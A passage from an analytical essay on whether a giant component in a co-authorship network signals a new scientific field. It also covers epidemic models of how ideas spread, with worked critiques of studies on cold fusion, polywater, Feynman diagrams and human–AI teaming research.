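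Bettencourt and Kaiser found some support in a model of how infections spread over long distances, which has β/ν = 0.46 and γ/ν = 0.10 when one of its settings is 1.8. This is weaker evidence than two matching numbers would normally be, because when d is 1, either ratio determines the other. That leaves only one number to match, and the model's setting can be adjusted to match it.

The data show that several fields started scattered and later became connected, at different sizes and mean degrees, but not that the fields share a set of exponents. Theory gives some reason to expect that they don't, since in Cirigliano and colleagues' results the exponents depend on how unequally links are spread. Bettencourt and Kaiser call the evidence "suggestive", and in their draft they call for studying more fields over a wider range of sizes.

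### What the indicator needs

The indicator does not depend on universality. An analyst can calculate P, S and path length for one field, and see whether a giant component formed, without knowing any exponent. Universality is more relevant to forecasting, but it would help little even there. It concerns the shape of the curve, while forecasting requires the critical mean degree, which differs between fields. Team sizes and the number of papers per author give a better idea of that value.

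In physics, a transition is universal if its shape, which critical exponents describe, does not depend on the details of the system. If all fields had the same exponents, we could not use them to tell whether a field joined up because of shared concepts, postdoctoral moves or larger teams.

To look for a transition in a single field, an analyst can do the following.

1. For each month, calculate P, S, the average path length, the mean degree and the number of authors so far. Ignore the months before P first drops to a low point.
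2. Find the month in which S peaks, the period in which P rises fastest, and the month in which path length peaks. If all three happen before the number of authors has doubled, report that range of sizes as the transition. If S is still rising at the end of the data, the field may be close to a transition, but the analyst cannot yet report one.
3. Repeat the calculation a few hundred times, each time leaving out a random tenth of the papers, and report the spread of critical sizes.
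4. Leave out, one at a time, the papers that merged two sizeable components. If the transition moves by years when one paper goes, give the name of the paper along with the date.
5. Check when the database starts. If the subject is older, ignore the first few years of rising P.

For a field with 100 authors, the fitted line for P gives a rough value of 15% at the critical point. A plain random graph of that size would have a value of around 20%. A largest component of 15 or 20 people is therefore about what a network at the threshold would have, and an analyst should not call it a giant component unless it keeps its share as the field grows.

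## Checking that the transition signals a new field

A giant component is a sufficient sign of a new field if it forms only when a field does, and a necessary sign if every new field forms one. Because US patents and arXiv as a whole show similar transitions, Bettencourt and Kaiser claimed only that it was probably necessary. Evidence from older disciplines counts against both sufficiency and necessity.

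### Transitions without a new field

Goyal, van der Leij and Moraga-González (2004), in *Economics*, built a separate co-authorship network of economists for each decade from the 1970s to the 1990s. The largest component grew from about 5,200 people (15% of authors) in the 1970s to more than 33,000 (about 40%) in the 1990s, and the average path between its members became shorter. The network's mean degree rose by more than 75%, to 1.67. *Small world*, a later replication, showed the same pattern with different software, a newer version of the data and another database.

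Economics had its own departments and journals long before 1970, so no new field formed. Missing early records can't explain the rise either, as they could in Barabási and colleagues' data on mathematics and neuroscience, because each of the economics networks covers ten years of papers. Goyal and colleagues point to cheaper communication and greater professional credit for joint papers. In their theoretical model, either change leads people to take on more co-authors, so they can't tell how much each contributed. Both changes could have had this effect without economists coming to share more concepts.

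The same growth can occur in the co-authorship network of a whole country. *Growth and structure of Slovenia's scientific collaboration network* (2010) reports that the largest component grew from under 40% of the network to over two-thirds in about 20 years. Slovenia's scientists work on many subjects, so the concepts of a single field can't explain this growth.

Limiting the indicator to young topics that start with a handful of authors isn't enough to defend it. Such a topic recruits from disciplines in which teams are growing and communication is getting cheaper, so it would tend to become more connected along with them. The analyst has to show that the topic became connected faster than those disciplines did.

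### Fields without a transition

Economics is also evidence against the transition being necessary for a field to form, since in the 1970s it was an established discipline with 85% of its authors outside the largest component. *Applying centrality measures to impact analysis* (2010) gives a similar figure for library and information science, where the largest component had 2,197 authors, about 20% of the total. That network covers only 16 journals, so it misses some collaborations, but the paper also suggests that the largest component would be bigger in experimental subjects such as biology and physics.

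General relativity in 1970 and the areas of social science with no giant component fit the same pattern. A giant component may still be necessary in subjects where people normally work in teams and move from one team to another. Where many people publish alone or in pairs, a scattered network is weak evidence that a field has not formed.

### Cold fusion and polywater

Bettencourt and colleagues concluded in 2009 that "pathological" fields seemingly never go through the transition, but their only example was cold fusion, which had 871 papers by 1,637 authors between 1980 and 2005. Seven of the nine fields in the 2015 study went through the transition with fewer than 1,000 authors, so cold fusion's failure to do so is notable. It is not conclusive, because sustainability science did not go through the transition until it had 6,285 authors.

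The list of papers may also be incomplete. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, used a specialist's bibliography with 1,309 cold fusion publications from 1989 to 2001. Bettencourt and colleagues' list has at most two-thirds as many, although it covers twice as many years. In the earlier example with five-author teams, a search that found 60% of the papers hid a giant component with 82% of the authors.

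Ackermann's yearly counts suggest a simpler reason for the scattered network. Researchers published 320 items on cold fusion in 1990 but only 20 in 2001, and more than half of the total came out in the first three years. Groups of co-authors become connected when their members write further papers with new people, and most cold fusion researchers probably left too soon to do that. If so, the network lacks a giant component because people left, which the number of papers shows more directly.

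Not everyone accepts that cold fusion failed as a field. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that mainstream scientists shut it out too quickly in 1989 and that it survived as an isolated community with its own conferences. It has recently received government funding in the United States and the European Union. Some of the three work on the subject themselves, and they describe their history as both incomplete and partisan. The main recent attempt to settle whether the effect exists, a programme funded by Google, had found no evidence of it when its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2019. Bettencourt and colleagues' data end in 2005, before this revival. A small community that has met regularly for decades might well have a connected co-authorship network by now, and cold fusion would then be an example of a giant component without an accepted discovery.

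Polywater, a supposed new form of water that Soviet scientists first described in 1962, is a second case. It turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Publications rose from 20 in 1968 to 132 in 1970, after an American group reported confirming the discovery, and fell to 5 in 1974. Ackermann counted 445 publications in all and compared polywater and cold fusion with science as a whole. In both, the numbers of papers and authors rose and fell rapidly, but authors per paper did not rise overall. That ratio was above the average for all science in only three of 13 years for polywater and five of 13 for cold fusion.

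Ackermann did not build a co-authorship network for either subject, and the number of authors per paper is not a substitute, because large teams can be as isolated from one another as small ones. But polywater would be an easy test, with only 445 publications to process. *Case Studies in Pathological Science* suggests a third candidate, the claim that a substance still has biological effects after extreme dilution.

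### What a sample of successes can show

The nine successful fields in the sample all formed giant components, which shows that successful fields often do. To use a giant component as a sign of success, an analyst also needs to know how often failed topics form one, which can't be estimated from a sample of successes.

Suppose that 100 new topics appear, 10 succeed, and all 10 form a giant component. If 10% of the 90 failures also form one, 19 topics have a giant component and about half of them are successes. If half of the failures form one, 55 topics have a giant component and only 18% of them are successes. The nine successful fields fit both cases equally well. Most new topics probably fail, since Bettencourt and Kaiser describe most new research directions as red herrings.

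Adding one failed topic barely helps, because even if 95% of failed topics formed a giant component, a topic picked at random would still have a 1 in 20 chance of not having one. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than a fifth of failures form a giant component, an analyst would need 14 randomly chosen failed topics, none with a giant component. Showing that fewer than a tenth do would take 29 such topics. Ackermann, too, concluded that researchers need to study more failures.

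Citron and Way avoided hand-picking successful fields, but their topic model can only find subjects with enough papers to have a recognisable vocabulary. Topics abandoned after a dozen papers are therefore missing from their sample too.

### A young topic with a scattered network

Topics that may or may not become fields are useful test cases because nobody can have chosen them for having succeeded. Zhou and Karaman (2025), in *Networks of the Future*, studied research on human–AI teaming, in which people and AI systems work together. They searched Scopus for variants of that phrase and found 966 publications from 2003 to 2025, with 2,860 authors. The co-authorship network had 475 components, and the largest contained 540 people, or 19% of the total.

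Zhou and Karaman interpret this as severe fragmentation into silos. For comparison, they report that the largest component's share is 59% in tourism research, 57% in computer science and 93% in biomedicine. They also found that the annual number of authors rose from 442 in 2022 to 779 in 2025, while the largest component's share fell from 6.6% to 4.4%. They warn that psychology may splinter into disconnected specialities.

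The same numbers also fit a young field that has recently begun to join up. The 2,320 people outside the largest component are in 474 groups averaging about five members, so the largest component is more than 100 times the size of the average group. For a network this size, Bettencourt and Kaiser's fitted line gives a largest-component share of about 3% at the critical point, and a plain random graph would have about 7%. By either standard, the actual share of 19% is past the transition. Zhou and Karaman say that the field appears to be at an earlier stage of development than the ones they compare it with.

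The decline in the largest component's share between 2022 and 2025 is weak evidence. A single year's papers nearly always form a scattered network because few people publish with two groups within a year. In a scattered network, the largest component hardly grows as authors are added, so its share falls. The largest component grew from 29 people to 34. If its share had stayed at 6.6%, it would have had 51 people, and one paper with a long author list could account for the difference.

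Zhou and Karaman also report that only 0.2% of possible links exist. This follows from the number of authors, since the average author has 5.9 co-authors, which is 0.2% of 2,860 people. They found that a few prolific people hold the largest component together, which they regard as a weakness. But Goyal and colleagues found that removing the 5% of economists with the most co-authors in the 1990s left less than 1% of the rest in the giant component, even though economics was already well established.

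Their strongest evidence for silos is a statistical model of who works with whom. The model estimated that the odds of collaboration for people at the same institution were 967 times higher in 2025 but 72% lower in 2022. The 2022 result is hard to believe for any science, and a swing that large in three years suggests a problem with the affiliation data or the model.

Whether fragmentation does harm is a separate question. Balietti, Mäs and Helbing (2015), in *On Disciplinary Fragmentation and Scientific Progress*, simulated scientists who search for a correct answer while influencing one another, and found that fragmentation limited progress. Their fragments are schools of thought that disagree about the answer, so the result may not apply to groups that have never written a paper together but agree.

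A keyword search also cannot show whether "human–AI teaming" names a field. The 19% could come from psychologists, engineers and computer scientists who use the phrase for different problems. To choose between these explanations, an analyst could build the cumulative network for each year since 2021 and see whether the share is rising.

### Null models

Each null model keeps some features of the real data and randomises the rest, so it can rule out only the explanations that depend on the features it keeps.

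| Null model | What it keeps | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random papers | Number of papers | Any set of papers this large would join up |
| Rewired links | Each author's number of co-authors | Apparent communities are a by-product of a few people having many co-authors |
| Shuffled authorships | Papers per author and authors per paper | Output and team size alone explain the giant component |
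| Shuffled labels | The parent discipline's papers and their dates | The field inherited its connections from the discipline |

Citron and Way built 100 co-authorship networks, each from thousands of randomly chosen condensed-matter papers. The real topics differed sharply from these networks, but this null model is a very weak test. If a random set contains 1% of the archive, someone with ten papers in the archive has only about a 0.4% chance of having two or more in the set. Almost nobody in the random network has a second paper, so there is almost no one to connect the teams. The comparison shows that papers with similar vocabulary tend to share authors, which would be true of an old speciality as well as a new field.

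*Rewired links.* The analyst shuffles who is linked to whom but keeps each author's number of co-authors unchanged. This suits the study of communities, but not the test for a giant component. In the earlier example of 1,000 separate teams of five, rewiring would join practically everyone into one component. The real network would then look fragmented by comparison, only because rewiring breaks up the teams.

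To shuffle authorships, the analyst repeatedly picks two author–paper pairs at random and exchanges the authors, canceling any swap that would put someone on the same paper twice. Each person keeps the same number of papers, and each paper keeps the same number of authors. If the network starts as 1,000 separate teams of five, with one paper per team, it still has 1,000 separate teams of five after shuffling, because nobody has a second paper to connect them.

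A real network usually forms a giant component later than its shuffled version because people go back to the same co-authors. If the real network is becoming more connected only because teams are growing, the shuffled one should too, and the gap between them should stay much the same. If a new theory or technique has given separate groups a reason to work together, the gap should start to narrow. An analyst can also test the effect of team size directly by cutting each later paper to a random subset of its authors, so that the distribution of team sizes matches that of the field's first few years. If the giant component disappears, larger teams created it.

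The analyst shuffles the "in the field" labels among the parent discipline's papers, moving each label to a paper from the same month and, if possible, the same journal. This is stricter than drawing papers at random, but it has the same weakness, because scattered labels seldom fall on two papers by the same person. A better comparison is with established topics of similar size in the same discipline. If their networks became more connected over the same years, the new field may only be following a trend.

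### Fields that split from older ones

The argument for the indicator assumes that a field's first researchers have not worked together before. *Social Dynamics of Science* (Sun, Kaur and colleagues, 2012) proposes a rival account, a computer model without scientific discoveries in which disciplines form when existing communities split or merge.

The model starts with one author of one paper in one discipline. Each step adds a paper, sometimes by a newcomer who teams up with an existing author. A random walk picks any further co-authors, moving from one author to a past collaborator and favouring pairs who have written many papers together. The paper belongs to whichever discipline most of its authors share, and all its authors join that discipline.

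At some steps, the model also tests whether to split a discipline. It divides the discipline's co-authorship network into two groups and calculates modularity, which measures how much more often links fall within groups than they would if rewired at random. If the division raises modularity, the smaller group becomes a new discipline. Two disciplines that share an author merge if merging raises modularity.

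Sun and colleagues tuned three settings for each dataset, then compared the model with records of nanotechnology papers, of authors tagged by discipline and of papers tagged by topic. The model reproduced the spread of papers per author, authors per discipline and several similar quantities. It matched disciplines per author less well because it made too many people highly interdisciplinary. The fit shows that social habits alone can produce disciplines of realistic size, but discoveries may still play a part, and Sun and colleagues offer the model as a baseline for measuring their effect.

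In this model, every newcomer writes a first paper with someone already in the network, so the network is always a single component. A discipline that splits off consists of people who already work together, so it will nearly always be connected from its first day. A field that formed this way would have no transition to detect. Network science started as separate groups, which does not fit the model, while peridynamics started as one group and grew outwards. Real fields probably form in both ways.

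An analyst can also mistake a renewed collaboration for a merger. Suppose several groups from one laboratory's old network enter a new topic separately. In a network limited to papers on that topic, the groups appear unconnected until two of them publish together again, and the analyst sees a merger even though they had already worked together. Missing early records cause the same error, but here the missing papers are on other subjects rather than from earlier years.

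An analyst can control for this with the authors' earlier papers.

1. Find the date of each author's first paper in the field, and collect everything that person published on any subject in the ten years before it.
2. Link the field's authors using only those earlier papers, and calculate the largest component's share. Count two people as linked if they had a co-author in common who never entered the field.
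3. For each paper that merged two sizeable components of the field's own network, check whether anyone in one component had already worked with anyone in the other.
4. Remove the links that existed before both people entered the field, and calculate the field's largest-component share again. Removing any links tends to lower the share, so compare the result with removing the same number at random.

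In the eight-author example, if C and D had written a paper on another subject in 2008, step 4 would remove their link and the largest component would go back from seven authors to four.

If the researchers' earlier network was scattered and the field's own network is connected, the field brought people together. If most of the researchers were already connected, the giant component is not evidence that the field did so. The new topic may still be a field, but the analyst will need other evidence, such as its own methods or journals. Comparing the two networks also requires reliable author identifiers.

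### Paying for links

Funders and researchers can create a giant component deliberately. Zhou and Karaman suggest that funders could promote or even require teams from several institutions, which would add co-authorship links directly.

In cold fusion research, a group of co-authorship links formed because a funder wanted the question re-examined. According to Messinger and colleagues, Google funded about 12 projects with some 30 researchers, some of whom then published the 2019 paper in *Nature* together. That paper links every pair of its authors across several institutions, but the programme had found no sign of cold fusion. The researchers did report new findings about metals that contain a lot of hydrogen.

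Very few papers could change the result, even if no one involved shared a concept or a technique. In human–AI teaming, the largest component would need another 890 people to hold half of the authors. The groups outside it have about five members on average, so connecting about 180 of them to it would be enough. A funder could pay for 180 joint papers, less than a fifth of the number already published. Or one person from the largest component and one from each of the 180 groups could sign a single consensus statement.

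Removing papers with long author lists would reveal the effect of the consensus statement but not that of the 180 small papers. To detect the effect of the small papers, the analyst can use funding acknowledgements to find papers from programmes that required collaboration, and recalculate the share without them. Waiting also helps, because groups that keep working together for several years after the grant ends probably have their own reasons to collaborate.

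### Predicting success in advance

No published study appears to have used the transition to predict which topics would succeed before the outcome was known. Bettencourt and Kaiser chose fields whose histories they already knew, and Citron and Way did not follow what later happened to their topics.

The nearest thing to a forecast concerns mergers between existing areas. *Knowledge Evolution in Physics Research* (2017) grouped papers from American Physical Society journals by shared references. In the 1990s, the strength of the connections between two clusters predicted well how much they would mix the next year, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking. It also found that splits were much harder to predict, because they were only weakly related to a cluster's size or internal structure. This is discouraging if new fields often form by splitting. The forecast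 also looks only one year ahead, uses references rather than co-authorship, and does not predict which areas will thrive.

Citron and Way's 50 topics now allow a proper test, because their data end in June 2015, more than a decade ago. An analyst could treat their classification as a forecast and count the new authors each topic has attracted since. If the transition signals a new field, topics with a dense giant component in 2015 should have attracted more new authors than those without one.

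The classification would also have to beat a simpler forecast based on each topic's number of authors and growth rate. Larger topics are more likely to have a giant component, and they may keep attracting more people for reasons unrelated to their networks. If the number of authors predicts success just as well, there is little point in building the network.

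## Estimating whether a field recruits faster than it loses people

A forecast based on a field's size and growth needs a model of why fields grow, and the usual one comes from epidemiology. Until they retire or change topics, active researchers interest students and colleagues in the topic, and some of these recruit others in turn. The field grows if researchers recruit more than one person each, on average, before they leave. If they recruit fewer, it shrinks unless people keep joining some other way.

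### Catching an idea

Goffman and Newill (1964), in *Generalization of Epidemic Theory*, proposed that the mathematics of epidemics also describes the transmission of ideas. They sorted people into susceptibles (S), who might take up a topic, infectives (I), who work on it, and removals (R), who have stopped or are no longer available. Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, write the model as three equations for how fast each group changes:

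dS/dt = μ − βSI − δS

dI/dt = βSI + ν − γI

dR/dt = δS + γI

The term βSI counts new recruits. It multiplies S by I because the number of meetings between two groups grows with the size of both. Active people leave at rate γ, so they stay for 1/γ years on average. Potential recruits lose interest at rate δ, and μ new ones arrive each year. The last quantity, ν, is the number of people who arrive from outside already working on the topic. (The β and γ here are rates, unrelated to the critical exponents with the same letters.)

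The number of active people rises only if recruitment plus outside arrivals, βSI + ν, exceeds departures, γI, so S must exceed (γ − ν/I)/β. With no outside arrivals, this threshold is γ/β. If β is 0.001 and people stay for four years, the field needs more than 250 potential recruits to grow. Outside arrivals lower the threshold, so a field with a steady supply of funded fellows can grow where it would otherwise shrink.

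Daley and Kendall, in *Epidemics and Rumours*, a reply to Goffman and Newill, warned that models of how ideas spread need not behave like models of disease. In their rumour model, people stop spreading a rumour when they meet others who already know it. Hardly anyone knows it at the start, so hardly anyone stops, and the rumour spreads however low the contact rate is. The threshold therefore depends on people leaving at a steady rate. Researchers who leave a topic because it has become crowded are more like people spreading a rumour, and the topic's early growth is weak evidence of whether it will last.

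### Adding an apprenticeship

Scientists usually can't publish on a topic as soon as they hear of it. In their 2008 study of six fields, Bettencourt and colleagues therefore added a fourth group, the exposed (E), who are learning the topic but have not published on it.

dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

N is the number of people in all four groups. The pool of potential recruits gains ΛN people a year, mostly new students, and loses those who take up the topic. With the division by N, β is now the number of people an active researcher would recruit in a year if everyone they met were still a potential recruit. S/N is the chance that a person they meet is still a potential recruit.

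dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

Recruits become apprentices, who start to publish at rate κ, so an apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years on average. Further contact with active researchers can shorten it, and the term with ρ represents this effect.

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

Apprentices become active researchers, who leave at rate γ.

dR/dt = γI

People who leave join the last group and do not return.

While nearly everyone is still a potential recruit, an active researcher recruits β people a year for 1/γ years, which gives the basic reproduction number:

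R0 = β/γ

Every apprentice in this model eventually publishes, so a longer apprenticeship slows the field down without changing R0.

The threshold is 1 because recruits go on to recruit others. With an R0 of 1.25, 100 founders bring in 125 people, who bring in about 156, and so on. With an R0 of 0.8, they bring in 80, then 64, then 51, and the field dies out after about 500 people have worked on it. That is still enough people to produce a substantial literature, which could appear to be growing for a few years.

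As a field grows, fewer people are left to recruit. Once it is under way, each active researcher brings in R0 × S/N people, where S is the number of potential recruits and N is the size of the community. This effective reproduction number falls as S/N falls. With an R0 of 3, the number of active researchers stops rising when only a third of the community are still potential recruits. The others may have joined, joined and left, or committed themselves to a rival idea, which removes them from the pool as vaccination would. A field can therefore stop growing even though its ideas are as good as ever, and new students can start it growing again.

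These equations treat the number of people as changing smoothly, but Vitanov and Ausloos point out that chance matters a great deal in a new field with only a few researchers. Such a field can fail by chance even when R0 is above 1. In the simplest version of the model, a field with n founders dies out with probability (1/R0)ⁿ. If R0 is 1.5, that is 67% for one founder, 13% for five and 2% for ten.

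### Feynman diagrams in three countries

Most studies that use these models assume that ideas spread by contact. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues had evidence of this in *The power of a good idea* (2006), their study of Feynman diagrams, the pictures physicists use to organise calculations about interacting particles. The diagrams began to spread in 1949. One of the researchers, the historian David Kaiser, had used letters, preprints, lecture notes and interviews to reconstruct who learned the technique from whom in the United States and Britain. He and two colleagues did similar work on Japan and the Soviet Union, where the sources were thinner.

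The researchers counted users of Feynman diagrams by going through each country's main physics journal page by page. They couldn't rely on citations, because many early authors cited Feynman without using the diagrams and later ones used the diagrams without citing him. The counts cover 1949 to 1954 for the United States and Japan and 1952 to 1959 for the Soviet Union. More than 80% of early adopters were graduate students or postdocs. Nearly all had worked repeatedly with other users first, and the researchers knew of only one case in which physicists had learned the technique well enough from print alone.

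They fitted three models to the counts. SIR has no apprenticeship. SEI adds one and leaves out the recovered group. SEIZ also includes sceptics (Z), who win people over to their own side. There were real sceptics, among them the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who blocked discussion of the diagrams in his seminar. These are the best-fitting values for SIR:

| Quantity | USA | Japan | USSR |
|---|---|---|---|
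| Potential recruits at the start | 114 | 34 | 1 |
| New potential recruits per year (Λ) | 40 | 12 | 33 |
| Recruits per active researcher per year (β) | 0.534 | 1.990 | 1.251 |
| Rate of dropping the technique (γ) | 0.0085 | 0.0087 | 0.030 |
| Rate of leaving the community (μ) | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| R0 | 12.0 | 49.6 | 5.7 |

This model has two ways to stop, so R0 is β/(γ + μ). For the United States,

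R0 = 0.534/(0.0085 + 0.036) ≈ 12.

The sum of the two rates implies that an American user kept using the diagrams for about 22 years. The data cover six.

Bettencourt and colleagues also collected millions of other parameter sets whose curves stayed within about 10% of the best one, and averaged R0 over them.

| Model | Country | Average error (authors) | R0, best fit | R0, average of good fits |
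|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | USA | 2.8 | 12.0 | 6.8 ± 2.0 |
| SIR | Japan | 1.8 | 49.6 | 16.9 ± 4.3 |
| SIR | USSR | 1.5 | 5.7 | 6.1 ± 2.0 |
| SEI | USA | 2.0 | 37.7 | 23.2 ± 5.8 |
| SEI | Japan | 1.6 | 150.1 | 105.4 ± 35.2 |
| SEI | USSR | 1.4 | 53.3 | 55.9 ± 28.8 |
| SEIZ | USA | 1.5 | 18.4 | 15.0 ± 2.2 |
| SEIZ | Japan | 1.6 | 74.8 | 65.2 ± 13.8 |
| SEIZ | USSR | 1.4 | 18.8 | 25.1 ± 10.6 |

Japan has the highest R0 in every model, which agrees with the history. Japanese physicists had visited the institute in Princeton where Dyson was developing the technique, they circulated an informal newsletter, and a rapid expansion of the universities moved young physicists around the country. The size of R0 is less certain. For the Soviet Union, it ranges from 6 to 56 across three models that fit the data almost equally well.

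SEIZ has the smallest errors overall, and the researchers prefer it, partly because it includes the sceptics and repeated contacts that they knew had mattered. But it should fit better, because it has twelve adjustable parameters and the other two models have seven each. It also fitted about as well when the sceptics had a higher R0 than the diagrams. The researchers therefore required the diagrams to have the higher value, because they knew the diagrams had won. A physicist in 1954 could not have worked out from the six years of data which side would win.

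Two features of the method raise the estimates of R0. First, the researchers appear to have fitted cumulative counts of everyone who had ever used the diagrams to the model's number of *current* users. By 1953, Feynman was working almost exclusively on superfluidity and Dyson had been persuaded to change subject, yet both would remain in the count. Because the count cannot fall, it looks as if nobody leaves. Second, the researchers did not allow μ to go below 0.025 a year, and the best American fits for SEI and SEIZ are at exactly that limit. With a limit half as high, the SEI estimate could have roughly doubled. Their conclusion that R0 is large because ideas have long lifetimes therefore partly reflects their own assumptions.

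### What a few years of growth can show

Some simple algebra explains why R0 is so hard to pin down. In the SIR model, the number of active researchers at first grows at a rate r, which is the rate of recruitment minus the rate of leaving. If T is the average time people stay, the rate of leaving is 1/T and

R0 = 1 + rT.

A few years of data give a reasonable estimate of the growth rate r but almost no information about T, the time people stay in the field. The American fit has r ≈ 0.49 a year, which is compatible with an R0 of 2.0 if people stay for two years, 3.4 if they stay for five, 5.9 for ten and 12 for 22. An apprenticeship of L years adds another factor, so that R0 = (1 + rL)(1 + rT).

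No one in a four-year-old field can have stayed longer than four years. The analyst therefore has to borrow T, the length of stay, from older fields, and should report a range of R0 values rather than one. Under the formula, any growing field has an R0 above 1 whatever T is, so estimating from a growth curve that R0 is above 1 adds nothing to the observation that the field is growing.

Even a field's growth rate is unreliable while the field is small. *The General Growth Tendency*, a study of publication trends in 37 well-known fields, found large random swings in growth while a field was publishing fewer than about 50 papers a year.

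Growth can also come from outside the field. Suppose a fellowship programme places 20 people a year in a new topic, people stay for four years on average, and members recruit one person for every two who leave, so R0 is 0.5. The field has 74 active people after five years and 114 after ten, and it levels off at 160. An analyst who assumed that members had recruited everyone would conclude that R0 was above 1. When the programme ends, the number of active people halves every five and a half years.

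Polywater is a real example of the same problem. If polywater researchers stayed on the topic for two years, the rise in publications between 1968 and 1970 gives an R0 of about 2.9, but four years later the topic was finished. Ackermann distinguishes an "information epidemic", set off by an exciting finding, from a "knowledge epidemic", in which publication continues and creates or revives a speciality. Both begin with the same steep rise. Polywater differed in that the finding was false, and the model has no parameter for that.

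### Six fields

The 2008 study fitted the four-group model to six fields.

| Field | Potential recruits at the start | β | Apprenticeship (years) | Time active (years) | R0 | Productivity exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 930 | 13.41 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 | 1.28 |
| Cosmic strings | 14 | 4.45 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.13 |
| Prions | 14,262 | 0.69 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.78 |
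| H5N1 influenza | 9,057 | 1.47 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.87 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 30,464 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 | 1.32 |
| Quantum computing | 11,627 | 3.78 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.37 |

Bettencourt and colleagues find that β is highest in the two purely theoretical fields and lowest in the two most experimental ones. This makes sense, because it is easier to teach someone a calculation than to set up a laboratory. The apprenticeships last from 1.4 to 5 years, which is also plausible for students and postdocs. Bettencourt and colleagues describe the R0 values as always large compared with those of infectious diseases, but three of the six are below 3, and estimates for measles are usually between 12 and 18.

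A field with a higher R0 does not necessarily grow faster. From the fitted values, the early doubling time is about 1.4 years for quantum computing and 1.6 years for carbon nanotubes, although R0 is three times as high for nanotubes, because nanotube researchers recruit slowly but for a long time.

The R0 of 64 for inflation is less certain than the study's margin of ±1.5 suggests. The study also reports that the fit is not very sensitive to β. In the fitted model, active researchers use up each year's new students so quickly that the supply of students sets the pace of recruitment. Halving β would halve R0 but change the long-run number of active researchers by only about 3%. The number of authors in inflation also grew almost in a straight line for more than 20 years, which provides very little information about contagion.

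The rates of population growth are also unreliable. The text gives 40–50% a year for the two technological fields, but the parameter table lists 0.04 for nanotubes and 1.03 for quantum computing. At a rate of 1.03, a pool of 11,627 people would pass seven billion within 13 years. The researchers say that the growth terms may not apply to the whole period. They included population growth in the quantum computing model only from 1990 because that gave an excellent fit, and they acknowledge that other models might fit equally well.

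The study's model predicted that research on nanotubes would begin to level off over about the next decade, and research on quantum computing within five to ten years. Quantum computing has grown enormously since. The pool of potential recruits expanded as governments and companies put money into building the machines, which a curve fitted to data up to the mid-2000s could not have predicted.

None of the six was a failure, so the study cannot show what values a field that is going to fail would have.

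### Papers per new author

The study's second measure ignores contagion and compares output with recruitment. For each year, the researchers plotted the number of new papers against the number of new authors and fitted the formula

new papers = C × (new authors)^η,

where C is a constant and η is the productivity exponent. (They call it α, but it is not the densification exponent.) When η is above 1, papers per new author rise as the field grows. For nanotubes, at 1.32, a year with twice as many new authors has 25% more papers for each of them. For prions, at 0.78, it has 14% fewer.

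Bettencourt and colleagues interpret an exponent above 1 as a sign of new opportunities, and one below 1 as typical of a dying subject. In quantum computing, the exponent rose from 1.00 to 1.37 around 1994–95, when new algorithms and experiments showed what the technique could do. This is the measure's best case. But H5N1 research has an exponent of 0.87, even though Bettencourt and colleagues describe it as growing fast with no sign of levelling off.

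The paper count includes work by established authors, but the author count includes only newcomers. Suppose everyone writes one paper a year alone and nobody leaves. If a field gains 10, 20, 40 and then 60 newcomers over four years, it publishes 10, 30, 70 and 130 papers. Papers per newcomer rise from 1 to about 2.2, although each person is as productive as before. The ratio rises faster in the last year than in the third because recruitment is growing more slowly, which leaves more veterans for each newcomer. An exponent above 1 can therefore mean that a field keeps its people or that its growth is slowing.

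Large teams could also explain the low exponents in the two biomedical fields, even if those fields don't lack opportunity, because one ten-author paper can bring in ten new authors. Dividing the number of papers by all the authors active that year, and giving each author a fraction of each paper, would remove both effects.

### Testing whether topics spread by contact

A good fit to a rising curve is weak evidence of contagion, because many processes produce rising curves. A better test is whether a topic spreads through existing contacts. Kiss, Broom and colleagues (2009) tried this in *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?*, using research on kinesin, a protein that moves along fibres inside cells. They found 4,021 papers from 1985 to 2007 and recorded when the first kinesin paper appeared in each of 171 subject categories, beginning with biochemistry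 and cell biology.

In their model, disciplines catch the topic from one another, and the chance of transmission depends on how often one cites the other. The model's count of active disciplines was off by at most about 9 of the 171. When the researchers weighted all the links equally, the largest error rose to about 20. So kinesin tended to move between disciplines that already used each other's work, which supports the contagion account, though the evidence covers only one topic.

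Their attempt to estimate the length of the apprenticeship had the same problem as the Feynman study. The best value was 15.5 years when they fitted the model to the number of active disciplines and 4 years when they fitted it to which disciplines were active. Each version did worse than the model with no apprenticeship on the measure it was not fitted to. They also assumed that a discipline never drops a topic, so their model has no rate of leaving and no R0.

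In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022) studied the whole life of a field. They used 1.45 million arXiv papers in 175 fields, which authors choose from a list when they submit, and calculated each field's share of all arXiv papers in each year. They then fitted a Gumbel curve, which rises steeply to one peak and falls more slowly, with one number for the date of the peak and another for the width. After they rescaled time by these two numbers, the fields followed a common curve.

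This result comes from only 72 of the 175 fields, of which 66 fitted the curve. Singh and colleagues kept only fields with at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and at least three years of data on either side of it. These criteria excluded fields that were still rising, so the data can't show whether every field eventually falls. The fall is also in a field's share of arXiv, which doubled in size about every six years, so a field whose share halves over six years still publishes as many papers as before. The largest mathematics field in the sample is combinatorics, which is centuries older than arXiv, so at least part of the early curve shows mathematicians starting to use arXiv.

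The curve therefore can't replace an estimate of R0. However, papers in the study's earliest stage had two authors on average, compared with 4.5 in the last stage, and combined more distant subjects. An analyst can check a young field for both features. In *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, Chavalarias and Cointet (2013) propose a rival to the recruitment account, in which a field's fate depends on its internal structure. They found that a field's density was clearly correlated with its short-term survival. An analyst could test whether density still predicts survival among fields with the same growth rate.

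### Recruiting people and connecting them

The recruitment threshold and the percolation transition, at which a giant component appears, look alike because they share an equation. If a field has a fixed pool of potential recruits, the share z who eventually join satisfies

z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z).

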